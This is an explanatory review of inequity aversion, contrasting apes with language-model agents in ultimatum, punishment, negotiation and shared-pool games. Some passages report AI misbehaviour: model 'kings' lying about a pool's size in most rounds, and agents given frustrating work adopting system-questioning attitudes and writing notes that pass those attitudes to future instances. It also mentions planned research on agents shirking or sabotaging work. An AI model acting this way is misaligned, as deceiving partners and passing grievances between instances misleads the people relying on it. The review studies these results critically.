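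The apes accepted the great majority of offers, all of which gave them something, when they had no outside option. They rejected offers more often when they had one, particularly after the proposer had chosen the split that was better for itself (p < 0.001). Proposers chose that split less often when the responder had an outside option (p = 0.033). Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano think the proposers were probably reacting to earlier rejections, not anticipating new ones.

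A responder could make these rejections without disliking inequality. In half of the trials, the proposer chose between keeping five pieces of food while offering one and splitting the food evenly, three each. A responder that refused got an outside option of two pieces, so one that cared only about food would reject one piece and accept three. In the other trials, the proposer chose between three each and one for itself with five for the responder, and the outside option was four. The same selfish responder would reject the even split, taking four pieces and leaving the proposer with none.

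In this second case, the formula gives 3 for accepting the even split and 4 − 4β for taking the outside option, so a responder with a beta above one quarter should accept, while one who only maximizes food should refuse. But the main analysis pools both kinds of trial. In the pooled data, apes refused more often when the offer was worth less than the alternative, as they would if they were simply maximizing food.

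A second proposer can also give the responder an alternative. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), two chimpanzees made offers to a third, which could accept only one. The proposers raised their offers over successive trials. Because the responder can reject a poor offer and still get food from the other proposer, it can put pressure on a proposer even if it cares only about how much food it gets.

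## Language models deciding whether to accept a low offer

The chimpanzees that never refused an offer may not have known that they could. Researchers can tell a language model that it may refuse by including the rules in its prompt, the text that describes its situation. They can also repeat an offer hundreds of times, or change one payoff and keep everything else the same. When Bin Tareaf did this with 12 models, several accepted or rejected offers almost regardless of their size, and only a few responded sensibly when refusing became profitable.

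### How researchers ask a model to respond

Some researchers ask a model for its acceptance threshold. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) give the model the rules of an ultimatum game over 100 dollars and ask for the smallest amount it would accept as responder. Others ask the model to respond to a particular offer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) state how much the proposer offers and keeps, and ask the model to answer with one word, "accept" or "reject".

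Asking a model for the lowest offer it would accept gives an answer that is easy to compare with human answers, but it assumes that the model has a threshold. A model that gives 30 dollars as its minimum might still accept an offer of 20. Having the model decide on many offers separately can reveal this, and can also show that its choices don't depend on the size of the offer.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely words. Researchers therefore repeat each offer and count the rejections. Collecting 20 replies from one model is more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people, so a rejection rate of 50% means that one model rejected the offer half the time, whereas in a human sample it usually means that half the people rejected it.

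Studies of this type go back to at least 2023. That year, Gati Aher and colleagues compared language models' decisions in economic games with human data, and John Horton proposed using the models as simulated economic agents. The models they tested are now several generations old.

A responder's average rejection rate doesn't show whether it has a threshold below which it rejects offers. Suppose an experimenter makes nine offers of different sizes to each of two models. One model rejects the four lowest offers, and the other rejects four at random. Both have a rejection rate of 44%, but only the first has a threshold, and only the first would give a proposer a reason to offer more.

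As with people, the rate also depends on which offers the responder receives. In Bin Tareaf's main experiment, each model responded to its own offers. The average offer ranged from 20% of the sum for one model to 60% for Qwen2.5-7B, which therefore hardly ever received a low offer. Only one of the 12 models matched the human average.

### Nine offers and a payment for refusing

Bin Tareaf therefore set the offers in advance instead of letting the models choose them. Each model faced offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points out of 100, with 20 games at each offer. Rejecting an offer earned the responder no points in the ordinary version and 40 points in a variant.

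All 12 models were small enough to fit on one consumer graphics card and open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In a name such as Qwen3-8B, the number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

The variant was meant to show whether a model calculates its best response or recalls the usual human result. A responder that wants as many points as possible should reject offers below 40, accept those above, and be indifferent at exactly 40. A model that only recalls the human result should reject offers below roughly a third of the sum, however many points a rejection earns. These predictions differ only for offers between 30 and 40 points. When the models made their own offers, seven of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could assess never received one in that range.

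| Model | Threshold when rejecting paid 40 points |
| --- | --- |
| R1-Distill | Rejected 37 and below, accepted 40 and above |
| Qwen3-14B | Rose from 25 to 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rose from 33 to 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fell from 33 to 10 |
| Mistral-7B | Fell from 50 to 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | Appeared at 30, with none in the ordinary game |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Did not move |
| Qwen3-8B, Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.1-8B | None |

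Bin Tareaf reports that one model set its threshold where the payoff requires, two moved theirs partway there, and two moved theirs the wrong way. The remaining three did not move theirs.

Qwen2.5-7B, one of the "partway" models, may belong with the successful one, R1-Distill. Qwen3-32B has a threshold of 30 and rejected 30 but accepted 33, so the thresholds appear to be the highest offers that the models rejected. On that reading, Qwen2.5-7B rejected offers up to 40 and accepted 45. It loses nothing by rejecting 40, because accepting that offer would give it the same payoff. Its individual decisions may have been noisier than R1-Distill's, but its threshold was just as profitable.

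Qwen3-8B is the clearest case of a model that ignored the payoffs. It accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Averaged over the nine offers, this policy earns 9.4 points a game less than the best policy in the variant. In the ordinary version it earns as much as the best policy, so an experimenter who had run only that version could have mistaken Qwen3-8B for a perfect maximizer. Bin Tareaf gives the number of games as 540, but nine offers, 20 games per offer and two versions make only 360, while three runs of the schedule in one version would make 540.

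At the other extreme, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B rejected nearly every offer in the ordinary game. On this schedule, that forfeits an average of 32 points a game, which the principal loses if the model is acting for one. No value of alpha can explain these rejections, because the offers included an even split.

Rejecting every offer looks much better in the variant. Rejecting earns more than accepting for six of the nine offers and the same for a seventh, so a model that always rejected would be right 67% of the time, or 78% if the tie counts as correct. The median model scored 61%. Bin Tareaf recognizes this problem and relies on the thresholds instead of the scores.

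R1-Distill, the only one of the 12 models trained to reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering, scored 98%. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games. This suggests that reasoning helps a model act on the payoffs it is given. But with only one such model, we can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of its other differences, and Bin Tareaf calls the result exploratory.

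Qwen3-32B is the study's main example of memorization. In the variant, it rejected offers of 30 and below but accepted 33 and 37, earning 7 and 3 points less than it would have by rejecting them. Bin Tareaf interprets 30 as the human threshold, which the model had learned from text and misapplied. But if the model had memorized that threshold, it should have applied it first in the ordinary game, which the human results describe, and it had no threshold there.

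Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the games, whether they recognized the experiment from its instructions. Recognition did not predict behaviour in any game. This weakens the simplest version of the memory explanation, though a model could reproduce a pattern from its training text without naming the source.

### What an envious responder should do

The 40-point benchmark applies only to a responder that cares solely about its own points. A responder averse to inequality would have a different minimum acceptable offer, and the size of the difference depends on what the proposer gets after a rejection. Bin Tareaf specifies that the responder gets 40 points in that case but doesn't specify the proposer's payoff.

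Suppose the proposer gets nothing, as in the ordinary ultimatum game. A responder who rejects is then 40 points ahead, which the Fehr–Schmidt formula values at 40 − 40β. Accepting an offer of s points, with s below 50, is worth s − α(100 − 2s). The responder accepts when

s − α(100 − 2s) ≥ 40(1 − β)

s ≥ [100α + 40(1 − β)]/(1 + 2α)

With alpha and beta both zero, the threshold is 40, as the benchmark assumes. With an alpha of 2 and a beta of zero, it is 240/5, or 48. This responder should reject 45 points and take 40 to avoid being 10 points behind. Bin Tareaf's benchmark would count that as a mistake. Any responder with an alpha above one half and a beta of zero should reject 45.

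| Alpha | Beta | Smallest offer accepted, rejection pays 0 | Smallest offer accepted, rejection pays 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Anything | 40 |
| 0.467 | 0.331 | 24 | 38 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 27 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 33.3 | 43 |
| 2 | 0 | 40 | 48 |

The second row uses the average human estimates from Nunnari and Pozzi. Envy raises the threshold and guilt lowers it, and here the two effects nearly cancel. On Bin Tareaf's schedule, a responder with these values would reject 37 and accept 40, as R1-Distill did. R1-Distill's result in the variant therefore shows that it responds to payoffs, but does not show that it is indifferent to the other player's share.

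The formula also explains both models that moved "partway". A responder with an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.5 would reject 25 and accept 30 in the ordinary game, then reject 33 and accept 37 in the variant, which matches Qwen3-14B. An alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.3 produce Qwen2.5-7B's thresholds of 33 and 40. The payment for rejecting should raise the threshold by 40(1 − β)/(1 + 2α) points, which is less for an envious or guilty responder than for a selfish one.

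These matches are weak evidence that either model is averse to inequality, because two adjustable weights can fit many pairs of thresholds. But they do show that a partial move isn't necessarily a failure to calculate.

The models whose thresholds moved the wrong way are harder to explain with the formula. As long as beta is below 1, the payment can only raise the threshold, so the fall in Qwen2.5-14B's threshold from 33 to 10 fits no responder that the formula allows. Mistral-7B also moved the wrong way, but its final threshold is more defensible than its starting one. It started at 50, which implies that it rejected even splits, and no alpha can produce that. In the variant it ended at 45, where a responder with an alpha above one half and no guilt should be.

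Guilt, rather than memory, could explain Qwen3-32B's results. With an alpha of zero and a beta of 0.2, a responder accepts everything in the ordinary game and has a threshold of 32 in the variant, so it rejects 30 and accepts 33. This explanation assumes that "no threshold" in the ordinary game means the model accepted nearly everything, and it requires a beta larger than alpha, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out for people.

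Researchers could test this by paying both players 40 points after a rejection. Rejecting would then leave no gap, so a responder that accepts less than 40 only out of guilt should raise its threshold to 40, while one following a memorized rule should stay at 30. If a rejection instead paid the responder 40 points and the proposer 60, it would have the same result as accepting an offer of 40. The threshold would then be 40 for every alpha, so the benchmark would be right for both envious and selfish responders.

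### Wording and the order of the options

Each of these thresholds also depends on how the prompt described the game. Bin Tareaf tested the effect of wording in the study's other games by changing either only the prompt's presentation or its content, for example by giving the model a selfish persona. Changing the content shifted behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changing only the presentation did so in 8 of 71.

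Those eight include some large shifts. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose whether to cooperate, reversing the order in which the prompt listed the two actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 40, even though the rules and payoffs were the same.

In the ultimatum game, Bin Tareaf measured the effect of wording only on offers, with two runs per version, which is too few for a statistical test. Nobody has shown that the acceptance thresholds stay the same when the wording changes. A model that accepts or rejects everything may just be choosing whichever answer comes first. Tak and colleagues found this in a different task, where Olmo3-7B Instruct seemed to have no preference between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds because it was largely following the order of the options. Swapping the order of "accept" and "reject"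 would be an easy way to check whether Qwen3-8B does the same.

Bin Tareaf also switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode, so that R1-Distill would be the only model that reasoned. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models' choices much more consistent. With it switched on, Qwen3-4B nearly always picked the option with the higher expected payoff when choosing between a sure sum and a gamble. Qwen3-8B's indifference to a guaranteed 40 points may therefore disappear when it reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points, so reasoning could also greatly change how it responds to offers.

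### Estimates of alpha and beta

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated both weights for Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. They ran each game 100 times, with the model playing proposer and responder, sums of 2 to 10, and whole-number offers. They report an alpha of 0.454 and a beta of 0.542. They describe the alpha as well below the human range, which they put at 0.6 to 1.0, but it is almost the same as Nunnari and Pozzi's human average of 0.467.

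Gemma-7B's alpha doesn't fit the responses it is supposed to summarize. Corazzini and colleagues defined the threshold as the lowest offer the model accepted more than half the time, and found it to be close to 1, so the model accepted practically any positive offer. A responder with an alpha of 0.454 should reject anything below 24% of the sum, which includes an offer of 1 from any sum between 5 and 10.

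Solving the threshold condition for alpha shows what such a responder does tell us. If it accepts y out of a total of T, then

α ≤ y/(T − 2y)

For an offer of 1 out of 10, this means that a responder that accepts could have any alpha from zero to 1/8, or 0.125. The lowest acceptable offer would measure alpha exactly only if the responder were indifferent between accepting and rejecting it, and accepting the smallest offer available doesn't show indifference.

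Whole-number offers can thus make a selfish responder, whose true alpha is 0, look envious. Its threshold will be 1, because no smaller positive offer exists. If a researcher treats that threshold as the point of indifference, the formula gives an alpha of 0.125 with a sum of 10, 0.5 with a sum of 4 and 1 with a sum of 3. The average over sums from 3 to 10 is 0.34, which is clearly positive but doesn't match the published 0.454. The paper doesn't show the calculation behind that figure.

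Corazzini and colleagues based beta on the average offer, which was between 46% and 48% of the sum in versions where the players had male or female names. As with people, a generous offer may be made to avoid rejection, so these offers are weak evidence for their conclusion that Gemma-7B is more averse to getting more than the other player than to getting less.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) used dictator-style games, in which the recipient can't refuse the split, so fear of rejection could not explain generous offers. Most models favoured equal splits, and their estimated aversion to inequality exceeded the usual human level. The models tended to keep more when the social context was removed from the prompt. Because the models controlled the division, these results don't show whether a model would give up money to reject somebody else's offer. Gemma-7B made near-even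 offers but accepted almost anything, which suggests that a model can offer fair splits without being willing to reject unfair ones.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, also tested directly whether such estimates predict behaviour in other settings. They measured models' preferences with 15 standard tasks, then had the models play three games about shared resources and contributions. The preferences from the tasks did not consistently predict how the models played. Estimates from one of the three games did help predict play in the others, so the models' behaviour had some stable structure that the standard tasks missed.

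Abels and colleagues also account for the possibility that a model plans badly, repeats its last action or occasionally chooses at random. Researchers who leave this out may mistake an error for a preference. Fitting the Fehr–Schmidt formula to a responder like Llama-3.1-8B, which rejected offers without any clear pattern, would still produce an alpha, but it would mostly reflect noise.

### Rejections after induced sadness or disgust

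People who are sad reject more unfair offers than people in a neutral or happy mood, and disgust has a similar effect. Tak and colleagues tested whether the same holds for language models. They used all 47 whole-dollar offers below half of sums from 5 to 15 dollars. In one method, the prompt described an emotional state for the model to adopt. In the other, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and added a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity as it processed the text.

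Qwen3-4B rejected more offers under both sadness and disgust, and most of the other models also shifted in the same direction as humans. Olmo3-7B Instruct was the main exception, with a weaker or opposite response.

The models resemble people less closely than this agreement suggests. Tak and colleagues point out that the ultimatum game and its emotional effects are well known, so the models may have learned the result from their training text. When the prompt supplied the emotion, the models tended to reason about how a person in that state would choose. In a gambling task, a model asked to show even mild fear never gambled, a far stronger reaction than people have. Altering the models' internal activity had smaller and more human-like effects, but they were less reliable.

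The experiment again measured rejection as an average, this time over all 47 offers. A sad model may have raised its threshold for accepting, or become more likely to reject any offer. The experiment included no even splits, so it can't show whether the model would have rejected those too.

These results don't show whether a low offer produces anything like anger in a model, because the researchers supplied the emotion before the offer arrived. In the monkeys and the students in Hefei, any frustration or anger came from how they were treated.

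### The larger models of 2026

Bin Tareaf's results may not hold for the much larger commercial models. The best data on how these models respond to offers come from Huang and colleagues, whose benchmark includes GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. They asked each model for the smallest share of $100 it would accept, and compared the answers with those of people who had played the game on MobLab, an online platform for economics experiments.

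They report the distance between the two sets of answers, but not the thresholds themselves. This distance is the average number of dollars by which the model's answers would have to change to match the set of human answers. In a second task, the model saw a person's choices in other games and then had to answer as that person would in the role of responder.

| Model | Distance when asked directly | Distance after seeing a person's other choices |
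| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.6 | 9.8 |

When asked directly, the GPT and Gemini models gave thresholds about as far from people's as those of Qwen3-4B, which scored 33.6. The GPT models came very close once they had seen how a person played other games, so they can evidently produce human-like thresholds but don't by default. Even then, they matched people as a group better than they matched individuals. GPT-5.6 Sol missed each person's answer by an average of 14 dollars.

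GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had a distance of exactly 32.4, which suggests that they all kept giving the same answer. Llama-3.3-70B had a distance of 33.4, exactly one dollar more. Both distances would fit if the first three models always asked for 1 dollar, Llama always asked for nothing, and the people asked for 33.4 dollars on average. Always asking for well over half the sum could also produce a distance of about 32, but it is hard to see why three different models would do that.

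If this inference is right, those three models are nearly pure maximizers in this game. A responder that accepts 1 dollar out of 100 has an alpha of at most 1/98, or about 0.01. The models would differ greatly from people because they refuse too few offers.

Claude Opus 5 must then have answered differently. The distance between two sets of answers can't be smaller than the difference between their averages, so Claude's average minimum would be within 14.2 dollars of the human average, or between about 19 and 48 dollars. An agent that acted on a minimum in that range would reject offers that GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would accept. However, the models were answering a hypothetical question, and the prompt included no principal who would bear the loss.

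A simple prompt can also give a model a human-like threshold. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave a model a short profile, such as altruism 2 out of 5 and risk aversion 4 out of 5, and had it play ten roles from economic games. By varying the profiles, they closely matched the choices of tens of thousands of people. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough to do this. They also tried fairness, but didn't need it to match people's behaviour.

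## Agents that are paid less or left with the smaller share

The capuchins had to hand over a token and the dogs had to give a paw, but a model that answers an ultimatum-game question has done nothing to earn its share. The closest equivalent for language models is an experiment in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Hall and Nguyen, 2026), in which agents did a job and then learned how much each member of the team had been paid.

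### Unequal pay for Worker C

The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarize a technical document according to strict rules. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four factors independently.

| What varied | Versions |
| --- | --- |
| Work | Accepted quickly with clear feedback, or sent back for five or six rounds of revision without a proper explanation |
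| Pay | Equal, unequal by performance, unequal by coin flip, or higher for a human-operated system |
| Manager | Respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | Nothing said, or a warning that low performers might be shut down and replaced |

There were 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. Afterwards, the agents used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate political statements about subjects such as the legitimacy of the system, labour unions and what companies owe their AI models.

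The coin-flip version is closest to the cucumber-and-grape experiment, because merit couldn't explain the difference in pay. But pay and the manager's tone affected the agents' attitudes much less than the repetitive, rejected work did. Agents given this work were more likely to question the system's legitimacy, and the largest shift was towards agreeing that society needs radical restructuring.

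Even this effect was small in absolute terms, at 2 to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. Imas and colleagues consider it meaningful because the standardized effect for Sonnet was 0.6, which is conventionally considered medium to large. But a standardized effect is the shift divided by the spread of the answers, so even a small shift can produce a large one if the model gives nearly the same answer every time. If Sonnet's shift was 0.3 of a point, its answers had a standard deviation of only half a point.

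The lack of a pay effect doesn't show that agents tolerate unequal pay. They learned about the pay only after finishing the task, so they couldn't show disadvantageous inequity aversion by refusing the work or doing less of it, and the survey measured their opinions. They also heard about the pay only once, whereas the capuchins saw the unequal food on every turn.

Even if pay had changed the agents' attitudes, the result would have been ambiguous, because the experiment had no control like the grape in the empty cage, a better reward that nobody receives. An agent that resented low pay might have been comparing itself with its colleagues, or it might just have learned that higher pay was possible. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some agents that the manager had money for higher pay but gave it to nobody. They could then offer every agent another document to summarize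 and count how many declined. Imas and colleagues plan to study whether agents with such attitudes shirk or sabotage their work, which would at least measure behaviour.

In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, agents each wrote a note for a future instance of themselves, and new agents read the notes before doing the easy version of the job. Notes from agents that had done the repetitive work shifted the new agents' attitudes in the same direction. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro advised its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice".

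Imas and colleagues think the agents are role-playing people who do such work. But underpaid workers are surely as familiar in human writing as overworked ones, so role-play alone doesn't explain why only the work had an effect. Part of the reason may be that the rejections took up several rounds of conversation, while the pay was announced only once. Some agents also wrote as if they knew they were in an experiment.

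Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a large effect of unequal reward in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*. Their agents, based on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rated how willing they were to do things such as help, donate and volunteer. When some agents received recognition or benefits for contributing and others received none for the same contribution, willingness fell by 25 to 32%. Unequal burdens lowered it by 19 to 23%.

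These ratings are also only stated intentions. Each agent had a profile with an age, an income and a personality, so the model was answering as a particular person would, and people resent unequal reward. The percentages compare answers before and after the unequal treatment, but an agent might also have become less willing because it had learned that good deeds go unrewarded, whatever the others got.

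### Paying to punish an unfair split between others

As observers in third-party punishment experiments, models do pay to punish someone for treating another person unfairly. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents based on four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent had the profile of one of the people.

In each of 60 rounds, one player (the divider) split 30 points with a receiver, who had to accept. The split ranged from 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favour. A third player, the observer, had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's points to zero. The receiver kept the same share either way.

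All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished 30% of the time, these models would have punished about 83%, 94% and 95% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3, Liu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 8.4, but the coefficient beside it corresponds to a ratio of about 90 million, a size that arises when a subject makes the same choice almost every time.

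People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished much more at a 16:14 split than at 15:15, but their punishment then stayed about the same up to 20:10. They were also less sensitive to cost, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more.

An observer could punish out of envy, because the divider ends up with more points than the observer has. But envy predicts a different pattern. For three players, the Fehr–Schmidt formula averages the observer's shortfall against the other two. An observer who does nothing is 5 points behind each player after a 15:15 split, and 10 points behind one and level with the other after a 20:10 split. The average shortfall is 5 points in both cases, and for every split in between. If s is the receiver's share, c is the cost and beta is zero, punishing is better than doing nothing when

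α(20 − s − c)/2 > c

The table gives the alpha that an observer must exceed to punish.

| Split | Cost of 1 point | Cost of 3 points | Cost of 6 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15:15 | 0.50 | 3.00 | Never punishes |
| 16:14 | 0.40 | 2.00 | Never punishes |
| 20:10 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 3.00 |

An envious observer should treat 15:15 and 16:14 almost alike when punishment is cheap, and should punish 20:10 far more readily than 16:14 when it is expensive. Adding guilt doesn't explain the models' choices, because it makes punishing less attractive by the same amount for every split. The models seem instead to follow a rule that any uneven split deserves punishment, and Liu and colleagues interpret the results similarly.

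The procedure may have exaggerated the gap between models and people. Both were asked to report their feelings before deciding, and being asked increased punishment more for GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than for people. The human participants also gave up very little, since a point was worth 0.01 yuan, but the models' points were worth nothing.

Zhou and colleagues ran nearly the same game with 54 people and five models. Two of the researchers also worked on the larger study. DeepSeek-V3 again punished unequal splits almost regardless of cost. But GPT-3.5 punished about as often as people did, whereas its odds of punishing were 35 times theirs in the larger study, and Qwen-2.5 rarely punished. Differences in the prompts or the human samples may explain the discrepancy. None of these models is recent, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

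A model's concern for equality between others also depends on how researchers ask about it. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, had models of the GPT-4o generation divide goods among several people. The models rarely produced the most equal division themselves. But when asked to pick the fairest division from a list, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the equal one. The punishment game resembles choosing from a list, because the observer judges a finished split and only has to answer yes or no.

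Refusing one's own low share is a different decision from punishing an unfair split between others. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer loses the amount offered, so the worst offers cost the least to reject. An observer's cost of punishing does not depend on how unfair the split is. The observer also hasn't been treated unfairly, and can punish by applying a general rule about how people should share.

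At least two models rejected low offers to themselves but rarely or never punished other players. Qwen-2.5 rarely punished in Zhou's experiment, but the version of the same size rejected offers of up to a third of the sum in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game. Qwen3-14B rejected offers of up to a quarter in that game, but it never paid to punish in Bin Tareaf's public-goods game, where players contribute to a fund that benefits everyone and can pay to punish each other. The median model paid to punish in 97% of its runs. Whether an agent punishes unfair splits between others is therefore a poor guide to whether it would reject a bad deal itself.

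Punishment didn't help the groups that used it. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment, and stayed constant only in the two models that never punished.

### One agent in control of a shared pool

An agent can also end up with less because another agent has more power. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, put four copies of a model in charge of a pool of 120 dollars for up to 12 rounds. In each round, every agent chose how much to take and earned a third of that amount plus a quarter of what remained in the pool. The remainder then doubled, up to a maximum of 120 dollars, but the game ended if less than 12 dollars was left.

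An agent gains about 33 cents from each dollar it takes, while a dollar left in the pool is worth 25 cents to each of the four agents. Taking more therefore earns the agent slightly more within a round, but it costs the group much more than the agent gains and can destroy the pool.

In the equal-power version, each agent could take up to 30 dollars. In another version, three "peasants" had the same limit, while a "king" moved last, saw what they had taken and could take everything left. The table gives results from five runs per model in each version. A peasant's fair share is a quarter of what the group can take without shrinking the pool, or 15 dollars when the pool is full. The equality score is 1 when all four agents earn the same.

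| Model | Runs lasting 12 rounds, equal power | Runs lasting 12 rounds, with king | King's average take of the remainder | Peasants' turns above fair share | Equality with king |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 30% | 1% | 0.96 |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 42% | 68% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 38% | 64% | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 0.93 |
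| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% | 0.65 |

When power was equal, every model's equality score was at least 0.98. Most models' scores still look respectable with a king, but partly because everyone became similarly poor. GPT-5's total payoff fell from $925 to $185, while its equality score fell only from 1 to 0.95.

The peasants behaved very differently depending on the model. In the run that Borah plots, GPT-4o's peasants held back throughout, and their king held back until the last round. GPT-5's peasants started taking more than their fair share in about the second round. Some of them reasoned that cooperation was futile, which Borah calls defeatist logic. When GPT-5 agents worked under a "boss" instead of a king, they waited until the final round to take more than their fair share. The boss also moved last but could take no more than 30 dollars.

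A selfish peasant would also take more, so this apparent resistance to an unequal arrangement isn't evidence of disadvantageous inequity aversion. If the peasant expects the king to empty the pool, a dollar it takes is worth 33 cents to it and a dollar it leaves is worth nothing, so taking more costs it nothing. The patience of GPT-4o-mini's peasants doesn't show that they accepted being poorer either. Their king took nearly everything in the first round, and the game ended before they could respond.

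To find out whether the peasants would give anything up, researchers would have to let them pay to reduce the king's take, or leave for a smaller but certain income. Borah's agents couldn't punish or talk to each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved much the same when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names, so the labels don't seem to have caused the results.

Borah took the design from an experiment in which human kings took an average of 18.16 dollars. In the first round, GPT-4o's kings took 17.40 dollars and GPT-4o-mini's took 72.60. But the people played only one round and had no future income to protect, while the models played 12, so a model that takes about the same amount in its first round isn't necessarily as generous.

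The comparison between human and model peasants is unusable as published. The figure of 13.41 dollars left in the pool by human peasants can't be right, because three players who can take at most 30 dollars each must leave at least 30 of the 120 dollars.

In another version, the king announced the size of the pool before the peasants chose, and could lie about it. An agent can't object to an unequal share if it doesn't know how much there was to divide. The kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six models understated the pool, which would encourage peasants to take less. GPT-4o-mini's equality score fell to 0.55.

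### Whether agents walk away from a poor deal

Agents that negotiate with each other over a purchase nearly always reach a deal. For *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 buyer-seller negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The two sides had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and earned nothing if they failed. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9% ended in a deal.

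The gains were often far from equal. Buyers received an average of 40% of the total with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The figure for individual Qwen models ranged from 53 to 91%, so the seller got 9% in the most lopsided case.

The bound from the ultimatum game also applies here, because if a seller keeps refusing, both the seller and the buyer get nothing. A seller who knowingly accepts 9% can have an alpha of at most 9/82, or 0.11. The sellers didn't know which of two levels of demand the buyer faced, but they had the information to work out the buyer's profit at each.

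Bad arithmetic has to be ruled out before this counts as evidence that the model lacks envy. The weakest model from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although both sides were instructed to reject them. The strongest models never accepted such contracts and still reached a deal every time.

Most of the deals between strong models were not lopsided enough to test for envy. The strongest Qwen model did worst as a seller against other companies' models, and it still kept 27% of the gains. Any seller with an envy weight (alpha) below 0.59 would accept that share, including a person with the average alpha of 0.467. These agents might well refuse 10%, but they rarely faced that choice.

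The agents also could not leave a negotiation. It ended only when one side accepted an offer or the ten rounds ran out, so an agent that objected to its share had to keep refusing until the end. People often reach agreement in such experiments too, but Liang and Xu cite a 2026 study by Kirshner and colleagues in which language-model agents were more inclined to agree than people, which may have led to more unequal deals.

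Agents reached agreement much less often in a game with five parties. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had agents negotiate five issues in a project, such as budget and location. Each party had a private walk-away value, the number of points it would get without a deal. A proposal needed four of the five votes, and one party secretly wanted the talks to fail.

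| Model | Reasoning | Games ending in agreement | Agreements that gave a party less than its walk-away value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 47.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | On | 41.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Off | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 99.5% | 67.8% |

In about two thirds of all games, GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning accepted a deal that left at least one player worse off than refusing would have. Like Qwen3-8B in the ultimatum game, it failed to protect its own payoff, and inequality was not the cause. With reasoning on, both Grok and GPT-5.4 Mini made fewer deals, and far fewer that left a player worse off.

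The failed talks are weak evidence that the agents objected to unequal shares. If the saboteur votes against a proposal, a single honest party can block it, and that party may just want more points. Each agent also saw only its own scores and a rough description of what the others wanted, so it couldn't tell exactly who was getting the better deal.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to interpret a failure to agree. In it, 13 agents haggle over a price with a simulated partner whose limits the researchers know. In some cases, no price suits both sides and the agent should walk away. In the others, a deal is possible and the researchers measure how much of the gain the agent captures. The leading models closed nearly all the possible deals but differed in how much of the gain they captured.

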